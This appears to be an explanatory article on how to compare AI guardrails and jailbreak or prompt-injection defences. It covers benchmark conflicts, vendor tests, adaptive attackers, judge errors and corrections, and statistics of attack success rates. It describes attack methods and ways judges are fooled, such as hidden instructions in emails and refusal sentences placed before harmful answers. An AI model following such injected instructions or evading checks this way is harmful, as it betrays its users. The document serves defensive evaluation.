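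Published results conflict on which size of Google's ShieldGemma is better. The 2B version beat the 9B version by 62.4% to 54.7% in Young's test, but the 9B version had the higher F1 in every field of GuardSet-X. Young also found that changing the instructions around the prompt could move the 2B version's accuracy from 48.6% to 69.3%, so its eight-point lead means little. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point in the same experiment.

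Two tests can also agree on a ranking for a bad reason. Young's test and the one by Kang and colleagues both rank Llama Guard 3 1B above the much larger 8B version, and both papers see this as evidence that larger guardrails aren't always better. GuardSet-X has equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, so false positive rates can be calculated from its published scores. For the policies of one group of employers, the 1B version caught about 46% of the unsafe examples and blocked about 46% of the safe ones, which is no better than chance. The 8B version did slightly better than chance, catching about 18% of the unsafe examples and blocking roughly 12% of the safe ones. Neither is much use, but the 1B version got the higher F1 score, 0.48 compared with 0.27.

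In Young's test, the 1B version caught 58% of the harmful prompts and blocked 36% of the harmless ones, while the 8B version caught 22% and blocked under 3%. Under the normal model from the previous section, d is about 0.55 for the 1B version and 1.15 for the 8B version. The 8B version therefore seems to be the better detector, but at a setting that lets many more prompts through.

Wang and colleagues' ranking depends just as much on the choice of measures. Prompt Guard came first on the average of all five scores, but would be ninth of 13 on the two security scores alone. A version of Llama Guard that checks the model's answers came second because it was fast and blocked few harmless requests, although it reduced the average attack success rate only from 23.7% to 22.5%. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested six guardrails against five attacks on agents that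 act in a physical environment, and found a similar trade-off between protection, usability and efficiency.

Artificial Analysis weights its three test sets equally when it averages F1. One has 450 prompts and another has 5,083, so a prompt in the smaller set counts about 11 times as much as one in the larger. The company concludes that no single guardrail is best and that the choice depends on how serious each kind of error is for the buyer.

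### When two scores are comparable

Mozilla.ai, a company that makes open-source AI tools, publishes a software library through which developers can run many different guardrails. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, part of the library's documentation, describes a strict rule for the scores listed there. Two scores can stand in the same ranking only if they come from the same dataset and match on five points:

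- the dataset revision, since ToxicChat, for example, exists in more than one version with different scores;
- the label mapping, which determines which answers count as "unsafe";
- the metric, so that an AUROC never appears in a column of F1 scores;
- the threshold policy, since F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5 is usually lower than F1 at the best threshold for the test data;
- the harness, the software that sends the prompts and reads the answers.

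The library's software enforces the rule by grouping scores that match and never showing the others side by side. It shows a missing score as a dash because a zero would look like a very bad result.

Under this rule, nobody could merge the four comparisons above into one table. The rule would also have separated the two results for ShieldGemma, which came from different data, metrics and harnesses. To find out which size is better, someone would have to run both sizes in the same harness, ideally with several sets of instructions.

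Two guardrails' scores can match on all five points and still not be fairly comparable if one of the guardrails was trained on the test data. Mozilla.ai records this with a separate contamination flag. Its documentation gives the example of a detector from the company deepset, which had an F1 of 0.91 on a dataset that deepset had used for training. The flag depends on someone knowing what the developer trained on, and developers don't always publish this.

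### Tests that vendors run on their rivals

Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing. Buyers comparing these products may find only tests by companies that sell one of them. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three well-known products with DKnownAI Guard, which their employer makes.

| | DKnownAI | Lakera | Amazon | Microsoft |
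|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts blocked, out of 852 | 822 (96.5%) | 812 (95.3%) | 743 (87.2%) | 715 (83.9%) |
| Harmless prompts allowed, out of 166 | 150 (90.4%) | 145 (87.3%) | 149 (89.8%) | 142 (85.5%) |

DKnownAI came first on both measures, beating Lakera by ten prompts and Amazon by one. All 1,018 prompts came from public datasets that had labelled them as malicious or harmful. Li and colleagues reviewed the labels and decided that 166 of the prompts were harmless. These were borderline cases, and a different decision about one of them could have removed DKnownAI's lead over Amazon.

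The team also decided what counted as a block, so the test compares four products at settings that one of the vendors chose. The team counted any severity above zero as a block for Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, but only the two highest confidence levels for Lakera Guard.

Azure Content Safety's scores show how much such choices can matter. It caught 84% of the harmful prompts here, but at most 13% of the unsafe social media examples in GuardSet-X and none of the unsafe finance examples. Li and colleagues used different prompts and switched on Azure's separate detector for prompt attacks. A score for "Azure Content Safety" means little unless the tester says which parts were running and at what severity threshold.

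All 166 harmless prompts also come from datasets of attacks and harmful text, so a company can't conclude that any of the four guardrails would block 10% to 15% of its staff's email.

None of this shows that the team set out to favour its own product. Li and colleagues published the counts and the rules for blocking, so readers can see how narrow DKnownAI's lead is. The test supports the claim that DKnownAI and Lakera caught more of these prompts than the other two at these settings, but it barely supports the claim that DKnownAI is the best of the four.

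Tests run by an outside company can also involve commercial interests. Artificial Analysis partnered with NVIDIA on its comparison, which includes several guardrails that NVIDIA makes. Artificial Analysis says that it did the analysis independently, and it has published the instructions it gave to each guardrail. Those instructions make the comparison easier to check than an unexplained ranking, but a buyer would still benefit from a second test by someone who has no partnership with a guardrail maker.

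### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Most of these tests use the same list of prompts for every guardrail, which makes them easy to repeat and equally hard for every product. But a fixed list doesn't show how a guardrail performs against real attackers, who adapt to it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some trained into the model and some added around it, using attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

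Nasr and colleagues warn that their new success rates for the 12 defences are "not necessarily comparable across defenses", so they may not be a sound way to rank them. They tested each defence largely on the benchmark from its original paper and chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that was. A defence that was broken quickly can therefore have the same score as one that took a great deal of work to break.

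Fixed and tailored attacks can both fail to rank defences. Fixed attacks may be so weak that they almost never succeed against any defence, and tailored attacks so strong that they almost always succeed against all of them. Between these extremes, identical attacks treat the defences equally but may be too weak to show what a determined attacker could do. Tailored attacks are stronger, but a difference in results may only mean that the testers found a better idea against one defence than against another.

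Suppose two guardrails for the email assistant are tested on the same 100 newsletters. Guardrail A blocks 99 and guardrail B blocks 90. An attacker who can see which newsletters get through might then need three more tries to find a reliable method against A and 50 against B. A scores better on the fixed test, but B gives more protection against that attacker. If the testers spend a week attacking A and only an afternoon attacking B, the adaptive test may exaggerate B's advantage.

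Testing every guardrail on the same fixed set of attack prompts is fair only if the prompts are equally new to all of them, because prompts are easier for a guardrail that has trained on them (contamination).

Wang and colleagues' results show how much the kind of attack can matter. Six of their nine attacks sent the same prompts to every guardrail protecting a given model, and the other three adapted to the whole system. Against Llama 3 with WildGuard checking prompts, a fixed collection of jailbreaks from the internet succeeded 0.4% of the time, while the strongest adaptive attack, which unfolds over several turns, succeeded 96% of the time. That attack succeeded over 90% of the time against nearly every configuration, with the exception of a guardrail called GradientCuff, at 64%, so it does little to show which configurations are more robust. Adaptive attacks aren't always strong, since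 the other two succeeded only 3% and 0% of the time against WildGuard.

Testers can also learn more from a fixed test by recording how each attack failed. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) compared six kinds of defence on paired inputs, one with an attack and one without, and checked whether the malicious text still reached the model. The model can't follow the hidden line in the newsletter if a defence removes it. If the defence only adds a warning and the model happens to ignore the line, the result depends on the model and the wording of the attack, both of which can change. The paper used two very small models, so its method is more interesting than its success rates.

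### Equal budgets for the attackers

One way to resolve the dilemma is to run the same attacking program against each guardrail, with the same knowledge of the system and the same number of tries. The program adapts its attacks to each guardrail, but the testers don't put more effort into attacking one than another.

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform for testing defences against prompt injection. It tests eight defences with a program that rewrites each injection in response to what the defence did with the last one, within set limits on candidates and rounds. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) limits all attackers to a single prompt without inside knowledge. It gives competing techniques of the same type an equal number of queries, then tests the defences against the strongest ones. Both designs define the quantity being estimated much more clearly than a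 collection of results from different papers does.

The result can still depend on the attack budget. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks of up to 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on the model failed after 247 to 277 rounds, while an output filter allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. A test of 200 rounds would have shown no difference between them. The forbidden outcome was a leak, which is easier for an output filter to recognise than a missing deadline. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, attacks on the most robust model succeeded in 13% of scenarios with 150 queries and in 34% with the full budget. Testers should therefore report the success rate at several budgets.

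Testers also have to decide how to restrict the attacker. In image recognition, they can limit how much an attacker changes a picture, but *AdversariaLLM* (2025) points out that text has no such natural limit. Testers usually limit the number of queries instead. In *Risk Under Pressure*, however, two attacks each had ten queries against the same model, and one needed about 13 times as much computation as the other to succeed in half of the scenarios.

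Counting computation can also make a large, slow guardrail look more robust than a small one that is just as hard to fool. *Risk Under Pressure* counts the computation of the system under attack toward the attacker's budget, and a large guardrail would use up more of that budget. This makes sense if the attacker runs the system, but not if a company runs it and pays for the guardrail's computation. *AdversariaLLM* tracks several measures of effort and separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of repeating it until it works, which helps if the attacker plans to reuse one attack on many targets.

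Even with equal budgets, the ranking can depend on which attacking program is used. *Risk Under Pressure* compared the open-weight model Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training, again with ten queries per attack. When another language model rewrote the requests, attacks succeeded in 98% of scenarios against the original and 75% against the version with extra training. With an attack that uses the target model's internal calculations, the success rates were 36% against the original and 67% against the other version. The ranking of two guardrails could reverse in the same way if one program suited the weaknesses of one of them.

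An equal budget can also put some attacks at a disadvantage. An attack that needs 200 queries to start working will appear ineffective if it is stopped after 20. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) runs each attack with the settings from its original paper, because a single budget for all of them might change how a method is meant to work. This makes sense for reproducing an attack, but when comparing defences it is better to test every defence with the larger budget.

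Attackers with equal budgets can also differ in skill. On some of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues tested, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded every time. More than 500 people took part in that competition, however, so the two sides didn't put in equal effort. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* suggests that skill matters too. Its attacker broke 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries against a Gemini model with its external protections running, whereas changing the number of turns didn't seem to improve an older attack. A buyer may therefore learn more from a test that gives a good attacker a small budget than from one that gives a weak attacker a large budget.

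The most useful version of the equal-budget test would therefore run several attackers against each guardrail and record the highest attack success rate at each budget. If two guardrails have the same false positive rate, and guardrail B has a lower attack success rate than guardrail A against the strongest attacker found for each at 10, 100 and 500 attempts, the buyer has good evidence for choosing B. A new kind of attack could still reverse the order, so the ranking should include the attackers used and the date.

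## How errors in judging attacks distort a comparison

A judge that miscounts successful attacks can make a comparison unfair even when the attackers have equal budgets. Suppose a tester sends the email assistant 1,000 newsletters with hidden instructions, and 100 of them make it leave Friday's deadline out of its summary. A language model judges the 1,000 summaries. It catches 90 of the 100 successful attacks, but it also flags 45 of the 900 summaries that include the deadline. The tester therefore reports an attack success rate of 13.5% (135 of 1,000), when the true rate is 10%.

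This judge has a true positive rate (TPR, the share of real breaks it catches) of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR, the share of failed attacks it counts as breaks) of 5%. If a is the true attack success rate, the expected result is

recorded ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

If the judge has the same error rates on two systems, the recorded gap between them is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With this judge, a true gap of 10 points would be recorded as 8.5, but the ranking would stay the same. The ranking can be wrong when the error rates differ between the systems.

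### Equal accuracy and unequal scores

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the recorded success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. Reporting only the judge's accuracy would hide the cause of the 14-point gap.

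Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Error rates can also depend on the attack method. Some methods add strings of nonsense to a request, and the model may reply with nonsense that a judge counts as a successful attack.

The choice of judge can affect a comparison more than any real difference between the systems. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four judges on the same 596 responses, each already labelled by three people. One judge was a classifier trained for the benchmark HarmBench, and the others were small general-purpose language models with a short grading instruction. The table converts Gao's results into the attack success rate each judge would have produced.

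| Judge | Recorded ASR | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 45% | – | – |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 97% | 16% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 65% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 17% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 6% | 1% |

Gao didn't tune the grading instruction or test a frontier model as the judge, so there are surely better judges than these three language models. But a paper that used one of the three without checking its judgments could have reported 3% where people found 45%.

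The language models were also easy to mislead. When Gao put a sentence of refusal before a harmful answer and left the answer intact, the language models changed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts, while the HarmBench classifier changed 0.4%. If language models like these do the scoring, a model that tends to apologise before it complies could look much safer than one that complies without apologising. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) likewise found that minor changes to a response could raise the share of harmful outputs a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

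Judge errors can also affect whether a company releases a model. *SURE* describes a procedure for deciding whether a model update is safe enough to deploy, and applies it to ten pairs of models with 12 judges. Depending on the pair, the procedure blocked the update with anywhere from none to 11 of the judges. Replacing the statistical test changed only one of 96 decisions, so the choice of judge deserves more attention than the choice of test.

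### Low success rates and false breaks

Strong defences are the hardest to compare, because nearly all attacks on them fail and any failed attack can be misjudged as a success. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% would be better than any in Gao's table. If two systems had true attack success rates of 0.5% and 1.0%, this judge would still record rates of about 1.4% and 1.9%. The more robust system's true rate is half the other's, but its recorded rate is only about a quarter lower, and over two thirds of the breaks recorded against it are false.

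A small difference in error rates can then reverse the ranking. If the judge's false positive rate were 0.4% on the weaker system and still 1% on the stronger one, the weaker system would score 1.3% and appear better.

Judges don't always overstate success. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the direction of the error depends on whether the true rate lies above or below

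FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR).

For the judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the errors cancel out when the true break rate is about 9%. The judge overstates rates below 9%, because false breaks outnumber missed ones, and understates rates above 9%. This makes a weak system look somewhat better than it is and a strong one look worse.

False breaks matter more when attacks are repeated. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, a perfectly robust system would have an ASR@100 of about 63%. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) estimates that with a false positive rate of about 0.3%, further attempts on a prompt would stop being informative after roughly 330. It also rescored a fixed set of responses from one small model. Requiring a second judge to agree with the HarmBench classifier raised the number of prompts with no jailbreak from two to 23.

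### Correcting the recorded rate

A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists have used this correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test since Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. For the stronger system above, (1.445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) recovers the true rate of 0.5%. The formula works only if TPR is greater than FPR, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. Otherwise, a flag from the judge is not evidence of a break.

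The correction matters most when the recorded attack success rate is close to the judge's false positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The model caught 87.1% of the true matches and wrongly matched 3.2% of the rest. If a judge of attacks had those error rates, a recorded success rate of 5% would be corrected to about 2%, while a recorded 20% would hardly change.

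Gao recommends a simpler correction, which is to multiply the recorded rate by the judge's precision, the share of its recorded breaks that are real. But precision falls when breaks are rare, just as the share of a guardrail's blocks that are real attacks does, so a figure from one test may be badly wrong in another. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 83.5% on Gao's responses, 45% of which were harmful. Suppose its error rates stayed the same on a system with a true rate of 1%. It would record about 17%, and multiplying by 83.5% would give 14%. The full formula would give 1%. (The FPR would probably be lower in such a test, because most failed attacks end in plain refusals that are easy to judge.)

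To estimate TPR and FPR, people have to label a sample of responses, and at low success rates they need to label many. Lee and colleagues provide a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate. When breaks are rare, most of the uncertainty that comes from the labels is due to the FPR, and the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(FPR × (1 − FPR) / m) / (TPR − FPR),

where m is the number of failed attacks that people have labelled. With a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 1% and 1,000 labelled failures, the margin is 0.7 percentage points, which is too wide to tell 0.5% from 1.0%. About 7,700 labels would narrow it to a quarter of a point.

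In this case, it takes less work for people to check every recorded break. In 10,000 attempts on each system, the judge would record about 145 breaks against the stronger one and 189 against the weaker one. About 45 and 90 would remain after people removed the false ones, so checking all 334 would restore the two-to-one ratio. This method doesn't recover breaks that the judge failed to flag, which can bias the comparison if the judge misses a larger share of them on one system than on the other.

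### Why each system needs its own labels

Labelling is expensive, so testers may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every system. Lee and colleagues show that this is sound even if breaks are more common in one set of responses than in another, as long as the error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when the error rates differ.

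Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. The judge, Mistral Large, marked each answer right or wrong, so the same statistics apply as when a judge marks each attack a success or a failure. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
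| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made the error worse, and its interval did not reveal the problem. The judge's TPR − FPR was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. A different method, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them, correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excludes the true lead. No correction can make the comparison reliable when the judge is this poor, and Fiedler advises testers to make a weaker claim.

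Attack types need separate labels for the same reason. If one method produces garbled responses and another produces fluent ones, a judge's average error rates may be wrong for both.

### The "coin flip" study

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of how judges' errors vary under attack. They used five attack methods and 100 harmful requests from HarmBench on four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. People rated the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and responses rated 3 or higher counted as harmful, even if the information was wrong. The team then tested four judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) against these labels.

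On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time, the overall accuracies were between 51% and 59% for three of the judges. Results varied with

- the attack: JailJudge's AUROC on responses from Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance;
- the model: the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of Llama's responses to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model;
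- the category and the request: average accuracy rose to 70% on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge.

In Gao's test, the same HarmBench classifier was right 90% of the time. Much of the difference probably comes from how Schwinn and colleagues chose the responses. To save labour, they had people label only the responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which any judge would get right. The "coin flip" therefore describes accuracy on the flagged responses only, and accuracy over all attempts would be much higher.

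Because of this selection, the breaks that StrongREJECT missed were also never measured. The study can show how many recorded breaks are false, but not the true positive rate (TPR) that the full correction needs. Schwinn and colleagues instead multiply success rates by precision, which can only lower the rates.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. It gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442. The larger number matches the two batches it describes (2,370 and 4,272) and the abstract of the conference version. The paper also says that 1,437 responses, or 78% of the total, were harmful, but 1,437 is 22% of the total. The 22% is probably right, because the paper says that each higher score on the scale had fewer responses, which would be impossible if 78% had scored 3 or more. The paper also gives two figures, 57% and 53%, for the average accuracy before the 41 easiest requests were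 selected.

If 22% is correct, almost four in five of the breaks that StrongREJECT recorded in this sample were false. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request, had the highest recorded success rate of all the attacks but the lowest after the correction for precision. With so many attempts, the judge was bound to flag some harmless responses as successful attacks. A defence tested mainly with Best-of-N could therefore look much weaker than it is.

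Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag independently had a 22% chance of being right, ten flags would have a 92% chance of including at least one real break. But a judge that misunderstands a request may wrongly flag all ten responses, so a person should still read some of them.

### Tests that need less judgement

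Testers can avoid many of these errors by choosing forbidden outcomes that a program can verify. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which agents handle email, bank accounts, travel bookings and chat. After each attempt, a program checks for a forbidden outcome, such as the agent sending a particular email or transferring money. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) applied the same checks to 13 models from six providers, so a judge's reaction to a model's style could not raise its score.

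Checks for whether an attack succeeded can be too narrow. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's task with the required details. If an agent tries to send money to the attacker but gets the account number wrong, AgentDojo records the attack as a failure, although the agent clearly followed the injection. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore reports both a strict success rate and a relaxed one that includes such attempts. The relaxed rate is better for judging whether a model resists injections, and the strict rate is better for judging whether the attack would have done harm. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises most injection benchmarks for relying on such simple matches, and recommends examining the agent's whole sequence of actions.

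The leak of a secret such as a long random password is even easier to verify, because a program can search the output for it with almost no risk of a false positive. The program will miss a password that the model spells backwards or describes in a riddle, but the tester can fix this by requiring the attacker to type in the password, which proves that the attacker obtained it. However, this method only tests for leaks, not for other kinds of harmful output.

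When no program can check an outcome, people can review disputed verdicts. In a competition run by Nasr and colleagues, human judges decided appeals for some scenarios. Appeals recover breaks that an automatic judge missed, but attackers have no reason to appeal when the judge wrongly credits them with a break. Appeals therefore raise the TPR but leave the FPR unchanged, unless someone also checks the attacks that were judged successful.

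When an automatic judge is unavoidable, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting its performance separately for each system and attack method. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a plan to check the benchmark's judges against human labels and measure their errors with every release. That would let readers tell whether a system had improved or the judge had changed, but a single error rate per release would not be enough to compare systems.

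### When the guardrail and the judge are related

Guard models often serve as judges, as versions of Llama Guard 3 and Aegis did for Schwinn and colleagues. The test is circular if the guardrail being tested and the judge are the same model or closely related models.

Suppose a company uses the same guard model, with the same settings, both to check its assistant's answers and to judge which attacks succeeded. Every answer that reaches the judge has already passed the guardrail, so the judge will pass it too. The recorded attack success rate will be zero no matter how many harmful answers got through.

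When the judge and the guardrail are related models, the bias is smaller but harder to notice. For example, suppose two guardrails each let through 30 harmful answers in 1,000 attempts. Guardrail A comes from the same family as the judge and tends to miss similar answers, so the judge catches only 6 of the 30 that A let through, but 27 of the 30 that guardrail B let through. Ignoring false positives, the recorded rates are 0.6% for A and 2.7% for B, although the two guardrails are equally good. False positives can also favour A, because A will tend to block the harmless answers that the judge would have mistaken for harmful ones.

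Using a judge from another family helps, but different judges can share blind spots, so a panel can agree and still be wrong. Schwinn and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy on the responses that all the others had misjudged. For three of the judges, it fell to between 17% and 30%.

The correction formula doesn't solve the problem if the TPR was measured on a general set of harmful answers. In the example, the judge might catch 90% of those but only 20% of the harmful answers that got past guardrail A. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of customer transactions, points out that if the judge flags nothing, there is no signal to correct. A recorded rate of zero puts no upper limit on the true rate. To compare A and B fairly, people have to label a random sample of the answers that got past each guardrail, including answers the judge marked safe.

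## How much data a ranking needs

Even if a judge makes no mistakes, an attack success rate depends partly on luck. In the Gray Swan competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, about 60 of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, a rate of about 0.5%. If the organisers had repeated the test with other people, the count might have been 45 or 80. Before ranking this model above one with a rate of 0.7%, a tester has to know how large a gap luck alone could produce.

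### An interval for one rate

The standard error measures how far a result typically falls from the true value by chance. For a success rate p in n independent attempts, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

or 0.064 percentage points in this case. The simple 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 0.37% to 0.63%. If testers repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error next to every score.

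The simple interval works badly with little data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that with 100 data points, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising.

| Breaks | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
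|---|---|---|
| 60 of 12,000 attempts | 0.37% to 0.63% | 0.39% to 0.64% |
| 2 of 1,000 attempts | −0.08% to 0.48% | 0.05% to 0.73% |
| 0 of 20 attempts | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals. The simplest version treats every true rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the test, then updates on the results. After b breaks and f failures, the result is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + b and 1 + f, and the interval is its middle 95%. For 60 breaks in 12,000 attempts, this gives 0.39% to 0.64%, the same as the Wilson method.

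Miller considers the simple interval adequate for large evaluations, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands of examples. For attack tests, however, the number of successful attempts matters as well as the total. If only two of a thousand attempts succeed, the simple interval includes negative rates, which are impossible.

### Attempts by the same person

With 60 breaks, the choice of formula hardly matters. A bigger problem is that all three methods treat the 12,000 attempts as independent. If about 150 people made them, each made about 80 on average. One person's attempts tend to resemble each other, because a skilled attacker succeeds more often than a beginner and someone who finds a working idea will use it again.

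Statisticians measure this resemblance by the correlation r between two attempts by the same person. If each person makes m attempts, the variance of the success rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

The design effect is 1 when r is 0, which leaves the interval unchanged. If r is 1, all of a person's attempts have the same result, so 80 attempts provide no more information than one. With m = 80 and an assumed r of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 79 × 0.02, or about 2.6. The interval widens by a factor of the square root of this, about 1.6, and runs from 0.30% to 0.70%. The 12,000 attempts are as informative as about 4,650 independent ones.

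We would get a correlation as small as 0.02 even if one attacker in five succeeded in 2.5% of attempts and the others never did. If instead one attacker in 20 succeeded in 10% of attempts, the average would still be 0.5%, but r would be almost 0.1 and the interval would run from 0.13% to 0.87%. Testers should therefore estimate r from their own records. The interval also widens if a few people make most of the attempts. If 15 of the 150 people made half the attempts, an r of 0.02 would give an interval of 0.21% to 0.79%.

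Dziemian and colleagues say that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results. Yet their 95% interval for attacks on tool-using agents, 4.68% to 4.96%, is about as narrow as it would be if every attempt were independent. They suggest that future rounds run each attack several times and use bootstrapping, which is explained below.

Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem when several questions share a source. Miller found that accounting for shared sources made the standard error up to three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing in which the standard errors from typical evaluations were 40% to 60% too small. Correct confidence intervals would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

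*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect with school mathematics problems written from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score about half the time, and doubling the problems per template from five to ten would have reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

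The same is true of attackers. In the main example, 150 people make 12,000 attempts, and the margin of error is 0.20 percentage points. More attempts by the same people would never reduce it below about 0.16. Dividing the original 12,000 attempts among 300 people would reduce it to 0.17, so recruiting more attackers is much more efficient than asking the same ones for more attempts.

### Scenarios as a second source of clustering

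Attempts in the same scenario also resemble each other, because some forbidden outcomes are easier to cause than others. Attackers broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. If each scenario received about 324 attempts and the 13 were equally weak, the correlation within a scenario would be about 0.009, less than half the 0.02 assumed for attackers. But each scenario received four times as many attempts as each attacker made, so the design effect from scenarios alone is about 4. Scenarios and attackers together give a design effect of about 5.6 and an interval of 0.20% to 0.80%.

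If a buyer only wants to know how the model performs in these 37 scenarios, the differences between them add no uncertainty, because a repeat of the test would use the same 37. But a buyer who wants to know how it performs in other scenarios of the same kind has to treat the 37 as a sample, so their differences do add uncertainty. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls performance on the tested scenarios benchmark accuracy and performance on the wider set generalized accuracy, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Most buyers care about generalized accuracy, since their own agents will face other situations.

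### Bootstraps and hierarchical models

The design effect is a good planning tool, but it assumes equal groups and needs a value for r. Testers who have the full records can use a cluster bootstrap instead. For the main example, it works as follows:

1. Draw 150 attackers at random from the 150, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the attempts of each attacker drawn, and calculate the success rate.
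3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the rates as the interval.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares this with a hierarchical bootstrap, which also resamples the attempts within each attacker and gives somewhat wider intervals. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a hierarchical bootstrap for agents that operate computers, and warns that resampling only the individual runs greatly understates the uncertainty.

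A cluster bootstrap is unreliable when there are few clusters. In Qiu's tests, its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. For a set of 40 programming tasks, the figure was 53% when the tasks came from two code repositories and 0% when they came from one, because resampling a single repository returns the same data every time. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) reports that clustering made its intervals about 1.5 times as wide. That test used only five clusters, so even the wider intervals may be too narrow.

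When there are few clusters, testers can draw on earlier tests. Qiu used the published results of other systems on the same benchmark to predict how much the scores of AI coding systems would vary. For a typical system, results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten. A red-team arena could use r from its last competition to plan the next one, although r differs from system to system.

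A hierarchical model estimates all the sources of variation together. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, a simple version is

log(p / (1 − p)) = overall level + system + attacker + scenario.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1. Each system, attacker and scenario has its own number, which raises or lowers the odds. The model treats the attackers' numbers as draws from a bell curve and estimates its width from the data, and it does the same for the scenarios. If an attacker succeeded in one of two attempts, the model moves its estimate of that person's success rate from one half towards the average for all attackers. This adjustment, called partial pooling, is larger for attackers who have made fewer attempts.

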